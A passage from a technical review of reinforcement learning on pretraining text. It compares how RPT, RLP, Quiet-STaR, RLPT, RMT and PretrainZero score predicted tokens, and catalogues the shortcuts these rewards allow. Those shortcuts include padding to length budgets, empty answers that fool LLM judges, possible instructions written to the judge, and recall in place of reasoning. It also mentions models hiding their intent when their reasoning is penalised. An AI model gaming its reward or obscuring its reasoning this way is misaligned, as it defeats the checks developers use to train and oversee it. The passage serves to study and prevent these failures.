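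Majority voting does not always end this way. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes early gains that can later give way to collapse. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) examines when votes can replace a verifier, looking at whether the voting errors across whole batches of questions share a component. Errors that push the model in unrelated directions should largely cancel out, but answering 0 to everything is the same error on every question. This problem does not arise with a real document, because the policy's outputs do not affect the target.

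Dong and colleagues did use a dense reward that depended on the policy's own predictions. It favoured wrong guesses to which the model already gave high probability, much as a majority vote does. This evidently did not create a self-reinforcing loop in their runs, perhaps because a right guess always earned more.

The first premise is the most secure of the five, but it only guarantees that the policy can't rewrite the target. The policy may still choose which words become the target, as in PretrainZero, and it may have memorized them in earlier training.

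### Predicting before the target is visible

Hatamizadeh and colleagues give the second premise a precise form. In a proof about RLP, they use the fact that the thought and the target are independent given the text so far. In other words, the policy is equally likely to write a given thought whatever the target turns out to be:

$$\Pr(c\mid x_{<t},\,x_t)=\pi_\theta(c\mid x_{<t})$$

Here $c$ is the thought, $x_{<t}$ the text so far, $x_t$ the real next token and $\pi_\theta$ the policy. For example, suppose a thousand documents have the same beginning, and 600 continue with "sunlight" and 400 with "light". Under independence, the policy writes the same mixture of thoughts for both groups. If thoughts about sunlight are more common in the documents that continue with "sunlight", information about the target has leaked.

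A leak would pay well. In the earlier example with these proportions, the model without a thought gave "sunlight" a probability of 0.2 and "light" 0.4. A thought that copied the target could push its probability close to 1, for an average reward of

$$0.6\,(-\ln 0.2)+0.4\,(-\ln 0.4)\approx 1.33\text{ nats}$$

The best a thought can do without seeing the target is to bring the model's probabilities to the true 0.6 and 0.4. The average reward is then

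$$0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.2}+0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.4}\approx 0.66\text{ nats}$$

Copying would therefore double the reward that perfect forecasting can earn, and the policy would learn nothing about how text continues.

In both RLP and RPT, the thought is independent of the target because the policy sees only the preceding text when it writes the thought. This guarantee covers only what the policy can read at that moment. The proof treats the target as a fresh random draw from the possible continuations, but a real document has only one, and a policy that saw it in pretraining may retain traces of it in its parameters. A later section covers memorisation.

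Some designs also show the policy text that comes after the target. In the missing-sentence task from the RLPT preprint, Li and colleagues give the model the sentence after the gap. If that sentence opens with "Since the sine integral is zero", the model can infer most of what the hidden sentence said. PretrainZero likewise shows the text on both sides of the mask. Clues from later text make the task easier and may reduce the need for reasoning, though they aren't strictly a leak because the policy still doesn't see the target itself.

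### Did Quiet-STaR's thoughts repeat the target?

Dong and colleagues argue that RPT avoids a weakness of Quiet-STaR, its 2024 forerunner. They write that Quiet-STaR's reward "tends to be hacked by repeating the target token in the generated rationale" and that this shortcut may harm the model. Quiet-STaR rewards a thought for making the following text more probable, so a thought that could copy the target would earn a high reward.

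Zelikman and colleagues generate thoughts after every token of a passage in parallel, and they use an attention mask to keep later words from leaking into the thoughts that should help predict them. The mask controls which tokens the model can draw on when it writes a new one. It is needed because the model processes the whole passage at once. Each token of a thought can draw only on the text before the thought, earlier tokens of the same thought and itself. The model uses the real next tokens only after the thought has ended, when it scores them.

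In Quiet-STaR, the model can't copy the target into its thoughts, so a thought that matches the target is a correct prediction. Zelikman and colleagues report that the most useful thoughts are sometimes "near-continuations" of the text. In one example, a passage on proving that two sets are equal breaks off after "The first of these tends to". The thought continues with "in some sense - to be the more difficult", which anticipates the idea in the printed continuation, "trickiest for students", without containing the word "trickiest".

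The reward also covers several real tokens, so a thought that names a single word gains less than it would under RLP. Zelikman and colleagues chose this to make the reward depend less on the exact next word and more on the meaning of what follows.

Dong and colleagues offer no example or measurement to support the charge. Zelikman and colleagues observed the opposite failure when they removed Quiet-STaR's mixing head, a small additional network that decides how far the prediction after a thought should replace the prediction without one. The model then always used the prediction after the thought, but it soon learned to ignore its thoughts and did no better on other tasks. With the mixing head, training on mathematical web pages raised Mistral 7B's score from 5.9% to 10.9% on GSM8K and from 36.3% to 47.2% on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. Thoughts that only repeated targets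 would be unlikely to produce such gains.

A weaker but more plausible version of the charge is that a reward for predicting text may teach a model to draft the continuation instead of reasoning about it. But this applies equally to RPT. Its policy can draft the next sentence in its thought and give the first word as its boxed answer, and it earns the same reward as a policy that reached that word by reasoning.

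### A comparison that the policy cannot influence

RPT's comparison is a short program that checks bytes. It has no learned parameters, and the only part of the thought that can affect it is the contents of the last box. A learned reward model's score depends on wording, length and tone, and a policy that produces millions of responses will find whatever features the model scores too highly. Dong and colleagues are right on this narrow point. A fixed rule can still be badly chosen, and the next section looks at shortcuts that fully satisfy these rules.

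In RLP, Hatamizadeh and colleagues use the same network, with the same parameters, to write the thought and to give the real token its probability. This raises the worry that the reward is self-referential. Their main reply is that the reward depends on the probability of the real token from the document. Since probabilities add up to 1, the policy can't become more confident in a wrong token without taking probability away from the others.

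The reply is sound because the policy acts as a forecaster here, not a judge. The document determines which token is scored, and the score depends on the logarithm of the probability the policy gave that token. Hatamizadeh and colleagues also cite RLP's benchmark gains, but these are weaker support because much of the improvement probably comes from better answer formatting.

Quiet-STaR's scorer is less stable because the mixing head changes during training, along with the thoughts it helps to score. Zelikman and colleagues note that even a thought that made the next token perfectly predictable would get no credit if the mixing head gave it a weight of zero.

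RLPT, by design, does not meet the third premise. Its judge is a neural network, and the policy writes one of the two texts that the judge compares, so training favours any wording that gets a 1. The judge has a narrower task than a model of human preference, because it decides whether a prediction matches a given passage, not whether a response is good. This should leave less room for flattery or padding. By Dong and colleagues' standard, however, it is still a learned reward with the usual risks.

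### What raises the expected score

Suppose 50% of writers continue a given opening with token A, 30% with B and 20% with C. The table compares four policies. For the exact-match column, each policy samples its guess from its own probabilities. The last column gives the average log-probability of the real token.

| Policy's probabilities for A, B, C | Expected exact-match reward | Expected log-probability (nats) |
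|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 | −∞ |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.45 | −1.26 |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 (the true shares) | 0.38 | −1.03 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.33 | −1.10 |

Exact match pays most for always naming A. Guessing in proportion to the true shares earns 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38. The log-probability is highest for the true shares, and this holds in general. For true probabilities $p$ and a forecast $q$,

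$$\sum_v p(v)\ln q(v)=\sum_v p(v)\ln p(v)-\sum_v p(v)\ln\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

The first sum on the right does not depend on the forecast. The second is never negative and is zero only if $q$ equals $p$. Statisticians call a score with this property a strictly proper scoring rule.

The fourth premise therefore holds for RLP in a strong sense, because a higher expected log-probability means a forecast closer to the true distribution, as long as the thought is generated without access to the target. Under exact match, the premise holds only if "better prediction" means naming the most likely token more often. A policy that already guesses tokens in their true proportions can raise its expected reward from 0.38 to 0.50 by no longer guessing B and C. This change adds no knowledge of the text and makes the policy's guesses less representative of how people write.

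The same numbers help answer the criticism of Quiet-STaR. Suppose a thought names A outright, raising A's probability to 0.9 and leaving B with 0.06 and C with 0.04. The expected log-probability is then −1.54, about half a nat worse than with the true shares, so a log-probability reward discourages blind guessing on average.

Quiet-STaR differs in that it ignores negative rewards, which Zelikman and colleagues found made training more stable, though they acknowledge that this may introduce bias. A thought that names A is then rewarded when A is right and not penalized when A is wrong, so training could keep some such thoughts even though they make predictions worse. This is a better argument for the charge than the one Dong and colleagues give. But RPT's exact-match reward favours committing to A even without such a bias.

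Exact match does offer a test for leaks. A policy that can't see the target names A with some probability $q(A)$, and so on, and its expected accuracy is

$$\sum_v p(v)\,q(v)\le\max_v p(v)$$

In the example, no policy can average more than 50%. Over a thousand such positions, a policy at that limit would average 500 correct guesses, with a standard deviation of about 16, so 600 correct guesses would be strong evidence that the policy had seen or remembered the targets.

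Nobody knows the true share of each possible next token after a given beginning in real text, because most beginnings occur only once. Researchers can estimate the ceiling on accuracy from a strong model's probabilities, but a better model may give a higher estimate for the same text. RPT's rise from 42% to 45% on easy tokens is not suspicious. A much larger jump could come from a leak or a real improvement, and accuracy alone would not show which.

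### Whether hard tokens take reasoning

The best case for the fifth premise comes from Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025), in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*. They trained small models from scratch to find the parity of a list of bits, each +1 or −1. The parity is the product of the bits. Some training sequences gave the bits and then the answer, while others also gave the running products in between, as a simple chain of reasoning. After the bits +1, −1, −1, the short version has +1 and the long version has +1, −1, +1.

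With 50 bits and long versions making up a quarter of the data, the model's most likely answers were still no better than coin flips after about ten million sequences of ordinary next-token training. It had learned to work through the long version correctly, but by default it wrote the short one and guessed. Tsilivis and colleagues then switched to reinforcement learning, rewarding only the final token. Accuracy soon reached 100%, and responses grew from one token to fifty.

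Simple arithmetic explains the change. Long responses are always right and short ones are right half the time. If a quarter of responses are long, then among the correct ones the share of long responses is

$$\frac{0.25}{0.25+0.75\times 0.5}=0.40$$

Training only on correct responses doubles the ratio of long to short responses each round, so the share of long responses rises to 40%, then 57%, then 73%. The reward does not score the reasoning directly, but it still strengthens the reasoning because reasoning leads to the right token more often.

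This shows that a reward for one token can be enough, but the setting is favourable because the bits fully determine the answer, a quick guess doesn't help, and the training data already contained correct reasoning to build on. Even here, when Tsilivis and colleagues started reinforcement learning too early, responses sometimes grew longer without the model learning to solve the task.

Ordinary text rarely meets these conditions. If a model can't compute parity, its prediction of the answer has the same entropy as its prediction of which of two equally common synonyms a writer will choose. RPT's filter therefore treats both cases the same, even though reasoning helps only with parity.

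Zelikman and colleagues suspect that for most passages of online text, extra thought makes little or no difference. On average, Quiet-STaR barely improved the prediction of arbitrary tokens. The gains came mostly on a small share of hard tokens, such as the name of a theorem or the start of the next step in a proof. Training on general web text also helped less than training on mathematical pages, raising GSM8K accuracy to 8.1% rather than 10.9%.

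Other words look hard to predict, but a model can get them right through shortcuts instead of the intended reasoning. *MMRPT* hides words in text that accompanies images, and warns that a model may recover a word from the surrounding language or from earlier exposure without looking at the image. It therefore uses a language model to pick words that can be determined only from the image, and hides them one at a time so that one gap can't help to fill another.

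So the fifth premise is true of some tokens and false of many, in proportions that depend on the text and on how a design selects its targets. The premise also doesn't establish that the writer was right, which matters for the later comparison with answer checkers.

The designs differ most clearly on the first three premises:

| Design | Did someone else fix the target? | Does the policy commit before seeing it? | Is the comparison beyond the policy's influence? |
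|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet-STaR | Yes | Yes, the attention mask hides later text | Partly: the policy supplies the probabilities, and the mixing head changes during training |
| RPT and RMT | Yes | Yes | Yes, a program checks for an exact match |
| RLP | Yes | Yes | Partly: the formula is fixed, but the policy supplies the probabilities |
| RLPT | Yes | Yes, though one task in the preprint also shows the following sentence | No, a judge model reads the policy's wording |
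| PretrainZero | Partly: Wikipedia's writers fixed the words, but the model chooses which to hide | Yes when it predicts, though it sees the text on both sides | Yes, a program checks for an exact match |

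## Shortcuts in the scoring

A policy that cannot change its target or tamper with the comparison can still find a shortcut, a way to score well without the reasoning the designers wanted to encourage. In the table below, "derivable" means that it follows from the reward formula alone that a shortcut raises the score. "Observed" means that researchers have seen a model take the shortcut in training, and "conjectured" means that the formula allows it but nobody has shown that models find it.

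| Shortcut | Status | Main defence |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting as little as possible | Derivable for RPT and RLPT | RPT asks for only one token; RLPT drops short target sentences, but not short predictions |
| Writing thoughts that do no work, or none | Derivable for exact-match designs; observed in a version of Quiet-STaR and in training on random masks | RLP scores a thought by its effect on the prediction |
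| Writing thoughts that help only the policy | Conjectured for RLP | The score depends on real tokens, and the designers read a sample of thoughts |
| Fooling the judge | Observed in training on questions with reference answers; conjectured for RLPT | RLPT's judge sees neither the thought nor the preceding text |
| Hitting a length target instead of predicting the text | Derivable for RMT; a similar hack observed in chart reasoning | The exact-match reward, if at least one prediction in the group is right |
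| Choosing convenient targets | Derivable for PretrainZero | A mask that the model never recovers earns nothing |

### Predicting as little as possible

Under RPT's prefix rule, a prediction earns the full reward if it matches the beginning of the continuation and ends where a token ends. Suppose the policy has a 60% chance of predicting the next token correctly and, if it does, a 50% chance of also predicting the one after that. One-token predictions then earn 0.6 on average, and two-token predictions earn 0.3. If four of eight responses predict one token and four predict two, the shorter predictions get an average advantage of +0.17 and the longer ones −0.17. Training therefore favours short predictions, however good the reasoning behind the longer ones.

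This does little harm in RPT, because the task is to predict one token. An empty box gets no reward, since a prediction must be at least as long as the first real token. But the way the tokeniser splits text can still make a prediction easier than it looks. If it splits numbers into digits, a policy that can only narrow a date to the twentieth century can box "1" and get the full reward.

The same rule is a weakness when the policy must predict a whole sentence. Suppose the real text continues "Hence F(ξ) = 2 sin(aξ)/ξ, which tends to 2a as ξ tends to 0." A policy might have a 90% chance of predicting "Hence", a 60% chance of then getting the formula right, and a 50% chance of then getting the limit right.

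| Prediction | Chance that all of it is right |
|---|---|
| "Hence" | 0.90 |
| "Hence", with the formula | 0.54 |
| The whole sentence | 0.27 |

The first prediction contains no mathematics and has the highest expected reward. A judge that follows Li and colleagues' instructions literally would accept it because it matches the beginning of the real text. Their filter removes short target sentences but sets no minimum length for predictions. Such a judge would even accept an empty prediction, because an empty string is a prefix of every text.

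Li and colleagues' policy tended to predict too much under the earlier, strict reward. Responses grew even longer under the prefix rule, but a response includes the thought as well as the prediction, so response length doesn't show whether the predictions got longer or shorter. A plot of prediction length over training would show this.

Other designs avoid the problem by not letting the predictor choose the length. PretrainZero requires the whole masked passage, and REFINE always compares five tokens. Another remedy would be to reward each correct token until the first mistake. In the two-token example, the longer prediction would then get an average reward of 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9, more than the 0.6 for stopping after one token.

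### Thoughts that do no work

RPT's scoring program reads only the last box in the policy's output. A careful argument, a page of filler and a justification for an answer the policy had already chosen all earn the same reward if the box contains the same token. Hatamizadeh and colleagues criticize RPT for this.

Useful reasoning still has a small advantage if it leads to correct boxed predictions more often. RPT's accuracy on easy tokens was 3.5 points higher than the starting model's direct predictions. Even if the thoughts produced that entire gain, the difference in reward would reach two standard errors only after about 1,600 responses with useful thoughts and 1,600 with idle ones. RPT's training run had about two million responses, so the signal exists, but it is weak for any particular kind of passage.

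It is hard to tell from reading a model's reasoning whether it produced the answer or merely preceded it, as an example published by Dong and colleagues shows. The text is a lesson on comparing fractions that breaks off after "18 x". The model considers 24 and rejects it, tries 4, then considers a backslash, another multiplication sign, a 2 and a full stop before boxing 4. The published excerpt gives no clear argument for 4.

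Models sometimes learn to skip reasoning, as Quiet-STaR did without its mixing head and as the model trained on random masks did in Xing and colleagues' racehorse example. An exact-match reward does not discourage this, and skipping is sensible when the model can already predict the word.

The same gap exists in training with verifiers. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures that models learn to guess and then verify because a reward for the final answer is the same whether the model derived the answer or searched for it. In text prediction, guessing and verifying isn't always a shortcut. The word that follows "go over some" can't be derived, so listing the plausible candidates may be the best available reasoning.

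RLP discourages filler better than RPT does, because it rewards a helpful thought more than filler even when both would lead to the same guess. But a thought can help by drafting the continuation, and if the draft contains the right word, the model may just copy it. Hatamizadeh and colleagues describe RLP's thoughts as scratch work that mirrors the text's tone and notation.

Several tests would help separate useful thoughts from idle ones:

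| Test | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Delete the thought and have the model predict directly | How much the model depends on writing a thought at all |
| Swap in a thought written for another passage | Whether the content matters |
| Replace the thought with filler of the same length | Whether the extra computation helps by itself |
| Cut the thought off partway and ask for the prediction | Whether the model had already chosen its answer |
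| Alter one step of the argument | Whether the prediction follows from the stated reasoning |

Suppose a model is right 45% of the time with its own thoughts, 44% with filler in their place and 42% with neither. Two points of the three-point gain would come from writing something before the answer, and one from what the thoughts contained. Cutting thoughts off partway tests whether the model settled on an answer too early, which *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) treats as a sign of shortcut reasoning.

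A thought often ends by naming the answer ("So, the next token is '4'"), so an experimenter should remove that sentence before testing whether the argument before it matters. Deleting the whole thought can exaggerate its value, since a policy that has always practised with thoughts may predict badly without one simply because the situation is unfamiliar. A swapped thought may mislead the model. Comparing several of these conditions would be much more convincing than using any one alone.

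The papers on RPT, RMT, RLP and PretrainZero report no such tests on their trained models. Dong and colleagues' keyword counts can't show whether the predictions depend on the reasoning.

### When the policy scores its own thoughts

RLP's policy scores its own thoughts, but it does so against the real next token, so it can't earn reward for confidence in a wrong word. The thoughts may still be false, or impossible for anyone else to follow.

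The false thought "Algae burn sunlight as fuel at night" would receive the same reward as the sound thought in the earlier example, 0.92 nats, if it raised the probability of "sunlight" by as much. So would a meaningless string that had the same effect on this particular network. The equal rewards follow from the formula, but it is a conjecture that training would make such thoughts common.

RLP's restricted update makes a private code harder to develop, because it does not directly train the policy to predict "sunlight" after a particular string. A code would have to rely on associations the network already has, or on ones that arise indirectly because the same parameters both write the reasoning and predict the text. With Kwiatkowski and colleagues' fuller gradient, the way the model writes its reasoning and the way it uses that reasoning to predict text could adapt to each other more directly.

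Hatamizadeh and colleagues examined 50 randomly chosen thoughts by hand and found them grammatical and relevant to the text. This suggests that most thoughts are readable, but even if all 50 were, up to about 6% of all thoughts could still be unreadable, at the 95% confidence level. A thought can also be grammatical and relevant without being sound.

They also argue that RLP's lead would have collapsed in later training with a verifier if the method had mainly made the model more confident in itself, and they report that the lead survived. This supports the claim that RLP does something useful, but it gives little evidence about the quality of the thoughts, since a verifier can also reward a right answer that follows a bad argument.

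A penalty for drifting from the original model would discourage strange language. Hatamizadeh and colleagues tried two small penalties and left them out because the average benchmark score fell from 42.17% to 41.35% with one and 41.44% with the other. Scores varied by almost as much between runs with different copy speeds, so keeping a penalty may have almost no effect on scores.

A direct test would be to give the thoughts to a second model and measure whether they also raise the probability it assigns to the real token. A thought that helps only the model that wrote it would be suspicious. Scoring thoughts for readability during training is riskier. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a review of work on reward design, cites experiments in which light pressure on a model's written reasoning could improve performance, but heavy penalties led the model to hide its intent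 behind harmless-looking text.

### Judges that accept empty answers

The best evidence on how judges like RLPT's can fail comes from training where a judge compares the policy's answers with reference answers.

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run that collapsed with the open-weight model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and consisted of openers such as "Solution" and "Thought process:", which the judge kept marking correct.

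Zhao and colleagues then tested ten empty responses on five sets of questions. The responses included a blank space, single punctuation marks and "Let's solve this problem step by step." The table shows how often each judge accepted them.

| Judge | Average (%) | Worst combination of response and question set (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B-Instruct | 80.6 | 95.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 66.8 | 90.9 |
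| GPT-4o | 14.6 | 53.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.6 | 31.0 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4 | 57.7 |
| GPT-o1 | 6.0 | 37.3 |
| Zhao and colleagues' retrained 7B judge | 0.1 | 2.9 |

In the Qwen2.5 family, judges with 32 and 72 billion parameters accepted more empty responses than those with 7 to 14 billion, which accepted fairly few and judged ordinary responses well. Asking the 7-billion-parameter model to reason first, and taking a majority of five verdicts, raised its average from 12.6% to 40.4%.

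Removing the question from the judge's prompt helped a great deal in mathematics. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct's acceptance rate fell from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH, a set of competition problems. On NaturalReasoning, which covers open-ended questions from many fields, it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%. RLPT's judge is similarly given the prediction and the real continuation but not the preceding text. That should offer some protection, though perhaps not much on general prose.

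The most effective defence is difficult to transfer to RLPT. Zhao and colleagues retrained their judge with 20,000 extra examples, each containing only the first sentence of a solution and labelled wrong. A sentence like "To solve the problem, we need to find the sets A and B" is worthless as an answer to a question, but it may be exactly right when the task is to predict the next sentence of a worked solution.

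By November 2026, researchers could predict which of a judge's flaws a policy would exploit. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) did 36 training runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, seven judges and 14 kinds of worthless answer. Before each run, they multiplied how often the policy wrote each kind of answer by how often the judge accepted it. This product, which they call exposure, estimates how often the exploit would earn a reward at the start of training.

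A policy exploited its judge in 12 of the 36 runs, and in all 12 the first exploit was the one with the highest exposure. The answer that the judge accepted most often was the first exploit in only six of them. A policy can learn to exploit a minor flaw that it hits often rather than a worse one that it never hits.

The policies rarely found these flaws without help. Only 19 of 174,760 responses from the original policy fell into any of the 14 categories, and three control runs with no training on worthless answers showed no exploitation within 300 steps. Before the other 33 runs, Lyu and colleagues therefore taught the policy to write worthless answers by substituting them for about a quarter of its fine-tuning examples. In six further runs they replaced only 3% to 3.8% of the examples, and the policy exploited the judge in every one. The collapse that Zhao and colleagues saw happened without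 any such deliberate training, so low natural rates don't guarantee safety.

A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers poorly predicted its resistance to exploitation. On hard problems, a judge with 97.9% accuracy was exploited in all three runs, while the model it came from, with 93.3% accuracy, was exploited in one of three. The more accurate judge accepted a lone opening brace on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original model. RLPT's similar benchmark results with large and small judges therefore don't show that any of those judges would withstand a policy that had found a flaw.

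All the exploitation happened on hard problems. When most legitimate attempts fail, a shortcut that the scorer accepts may be the only success in its group. If advantages are divided by the group's standard deviation, as DeepSeek does, a single success among eight responses has an advantage of about 2.6, compared with 1 when half the group succeeds. RLPT is clearly exposed to this risk, since all eight of the small model's predictions failed on most prompts.

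RLPT's prefix rule adds a further risk. A policy is unlikely to answer a mathematics problem with a lone brace, but "Hence" and "Solution:" are natural and sometimes correct ways to continue a text. The policy will therefore produce such openers without any seeding, and a lenient judge could reward them often. This is a conjecture about RLPT, since Li and colleagues report no such collapse.

*Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that weaker judges may also accept very long wrong answers to factual questions, which would distort training. RLPT's judge reads only the marked prediction, so a persuasive chain of thought can't influence it. But a policy could in principle write instructions to the judge in the prediction, since the prediction is part of the judge's prompt. Several of the 14 categories in Lyu and colleagues' experiments are attempts to do this.

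Newer judges are much harder to fool with known tricks. Qwen3.8-27B, released in 2026, accepted "Thought process:" on 1.5% of Lyu and colleagues' test problems, "True" on 0.4%, and none of the other strings. Blocking tricks one at a time is less promising. When Lyu and colleagues repeated two runs with the winning exploit blocked, another replaced it, and the first exploitation came only 10 and 20 steps later.

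### Extra terms in the reward

RMT combines its exact-match reward with a reward for matching a length budget. If all eight predictions are wrong, every response gets an exact-match reward of zero, so the reinforcement-learning signal comes entirely from the length reward.

Tian and colleagues give the length reward a weight $w$ and the exact match a weight $1-w$, but do not report the value of $w$. It might seem that a small weight would keep the length reward in its place. When all the predictions are wrong, it doesn't, because they divide each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. With $\ell_i$ for the length reward of response $i$, $\bar\ell$ for the group's average and $\sigma_\ell$ for its standard deviation,

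$$A_i=\frac{w\,\ell_i-w\,\bar\ell}{w\,\sigma_\ell+\delta}\approx\frac{\ell_i-\bar\ell}{\sigma_\ell}$$

where $\delta$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The weight cancels. The table shows a group of eight wrong predictions with a budget of 400 tokens and a maximum length reward of 1.

| Length of thought (tokens) | Length reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.25 | −0.82 |
| 200 | 0.50 | 0 |
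| 300 | 0.75 | +0.82 |
| 400 | 1.00 | +1.63 |
| 500 | 0.75 | +0.82 |
| 600 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 700 | 0.25 | −0.82 |
| 800 | 0 | −1.63 |

The policy becomes much more likely to write the 400-token thought, regardless of its content and even though it led to the wrong token. Under RPT's plain exact-match reward, all eight advantages would be zero.

Such groups must have been common at the start of RMT's training. The two starting models were 3.09% and 6.02% accurate when thinking first, so all eight attempts would fail at 78% and 61% of positions, respectively, if every position were equally difficult. Positions differ in difficulty, which makes these shares higher. Unless the training positions were much easier than the test positions, most of the early reinforcement was based on length.

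The budget starts at 800 tokens, so the length reward initially encourages padding. A policy that is ready to answer after 100 tokens earns one-eighth of the maximum length reward if it stops there, and the full amount if it adds 700 tokens of filler. As the budget shrinks, the incentive shifts towards brevity.

The length reward matters less once some predictions in a group are right. If $w$ is below one-half and the maximum length reward is 1, every right prediction scores higher than every wrong one. With a larger weight, a wrong prediction of the ideal length could outscore a right one that went far over budget. Removing the budget lowered accuracy with both starting models in Tian and colleagues' tests, so the length reward evidently did not ruin training.

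*Monitorable Chart Reasoning Agents via Verifiable Process Rewards* (2026) describes a similar hack in a different kind of training, in which a model earned a reward for longer reasoning about charts. Reward hacking appeared early and could make training collapse permanently. The developers had to give zero reward to responses with more than five line breaks in a row, and introduced a smaller reward at 100 tokens so the model would lengthen its reasoning gradually.

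*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* concludes that each added term gives a policy something new to exploit. RMT could be fixed simply by giving the length reward only for correct predictions, so that a group of eight failures would produce no update. Dong and colleagues' conditional reward works this way. If every response in a group is wrong, they suggest giving all of them zero or the same small penalty. Either choice makes the advantages zero.

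### Targets that the model chooses

PretrainZero gives the highest reward for masks that the model recovers in about a quarter of its attempts, but the reward depends only on the success rate, not on the reason for it.

Suppose four adjectives would fit a gap equally well, and the model picks one at random each time. Its success rate is 25%, and the expected reward for proposing the mask is 0.65, almost the maximum. A mask that requires reasoning, and that the model fills correctly just as often, gets no higher reward. The rule against impossible masks removes the adjective only if all eight attempts miss it, which happens 10% of the time.

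This exploit works only while the model's predictions vary. If the model always guesses the same adjective, its eight attempts are either all right or all wrong, and the mask earns no reward in either case. When some candidates are more likely than others, the exact-match reward pushes the model to settle on the most common one, so the mask's reward gradually falls to zero.

PretrainZero guards well against a more obvious risk, that the model might set itself easy questions. If the model always recovers a mask, proposing it earns no reward and the predictions get zero advantage. The model also chooses only which words to hide, not which paragraphs they come from.

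Copying is another possible shortcut. In the variant that hid only one of several occurrences of the chosen words, the model could sometimes have found the answer elsewhere in the paragraph.

The model was instructed to mask whole entities, but some of its masks covered only part of a word. Spelling may be enough to recover the missing part, so these targets may not require reasoning. Xing and colleagues nevertheless kept them in the main version. Counting the chosen masks by type, and comparing each type's success rate with and without a thought, would show how many of them reward reasoning.

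## Recalling the text instead of reasoning about it

The 2025 proposals hold out a target only by hiding it while the policy generates its reasoning. The policy may still have memorized the target, because the models in these experiments were already trained on much of the public web.

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed Qwen2.5-7B only the opening words of a competition problem from the benchmark MATH-500: "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". The model completed the question word for word, asking when $2^{24}$ is a perfect $n$th power, and then gave the right answer, 7. Nothing in the prompt pointed to $2^{24}$. Llama3.1-8B, a model from Meta, continued the same words with a different problem, one about divisors.

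In a text-prediction exercise, Qwen would have earned the full reward for this continuation. Neither an exact-match program nor a judge model has any information about where a prediction came from. The information-gain reward can even be higher for recall than for reasoning. In the earlier example, a thought that raised the probability of "sunlight" from 0.2 to 0.5 earned 0.92 nats. A thought that quoted the source from memory might raise it to 0.95 and earn 1.56 nats.

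Memory of this kind also makes the independence assumption in RLP's proof less likely to hold. Most long openings occur in only one document, so a model can use an opening to recall a passage it has memorized.

A model needs to recall some facts, such as Coulomb's law when it continues a sentence about electric force. Recall is a problem only when the model remembers the sentence itself instead of the physics. A passage that the model always recites does no direct harm, because all its attempts succeed and every advantage is zero. A partly memorized passage is worse, because only some attempts retrieve it and training reinforces whatever led to the retrieval.

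### Which texts the models already know

Wu and colleagues measured recitation by giving models the first 60% of each problem and counting how often they reproduced the rest exactly. The May 2025 version of LiveMathBench is a newer benchmark.

| Exact completions (%) | MATH-500 | AMC | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveMathBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 54.6 | 42.2 | 20.0 | 0 | 0 |
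| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2 | 33.7 | 13.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 21.8 | 33.7 | 16.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 32.0 | 41.0 | 23.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 43.6 | 48.2 | 33.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 3.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The drop to zero on the newer problems is strong evidence of memorization, because a model that was just good at guessing how competition problems continue would also complete some of the newer ones. Larger Qwen3 base models also recite more.

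RPT could have this problem. Dong and colleagues trained and validated it on Omni-MATH, whose problems come from public websites, and they started from a model derived from Qwen2.5-14B. They do not report checking whether the starting model's earlier training data included text from Omni-MATH. Wu and colleagues tested neither this model nor Omni-MATH, so the amount of overlap is unknown.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that such overlap is unlikely because the listed training sources of Qwen2.5-Math don't include AMC, AIME or Omni-MATH, which supplied some of the paper's own training problems. But Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduces AMC and AIME problems anyway, so the list doesn't rule out overlap. Those problems are widely available online, and a general web crawl could easily have included them.

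RPT's accuracy test happens to exclude some memorized text because it includes only positions where the starting model's own entropy is above 0.5. If that model gives one token a probability of 0.95 and another the remaining 0.05, the entropy is only about 0.2, so the test leaves out passages that the model recites confidently. The training filter protects less against recall because it uses a model with only 1.5 billion parameters. A smaller model has probably memorized less, so the filter can keep tokens as hard even when the larger starting model has partly memorized them.

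RPT's printed thoughts contain phrases such as "perhaps in the original, the next part was an example". Another thought raises the possibility that "the original answer was longer" and got cut off. These phrases show that the policy is trying to reconstruct a particular document, but they are poor evidence that it remembers one, since a policy that remembered the passage would have less reason to write "perhaps". Dong and colleagues count "original answer" as a keyword for reflection, but in this task it may just refer to the hidden text.

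Li and colleagues removed passages from the RLPT data that overlap with their development and evaluation sets, so the policy doesn't learn the benchmark questions during RLPT. But it may have already seen both the benchmarks and the RLPT texts in its original pretraining. Wikipedia and arXiv, two of RLPT's sources, are common pretraining material, and the Qwen3 base models in the preprint are among those that reproduce MATH-500 text from memory.

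The RLP experiments on the 12-billion-parameter Nemotron model started from a checkpoint already trained on 19.8 trillion tokens. Hatamizadeh and colleagues cite the same Nvidia report for the model and for their general-purpose text, which suggests that the text came from the model's pretraining pool but doesn't prove that the checkpoint had trained on the same documents. They also describe RLP as learning to think on the data that ordinary pretraining uses, so reusing that data is part of the idea.

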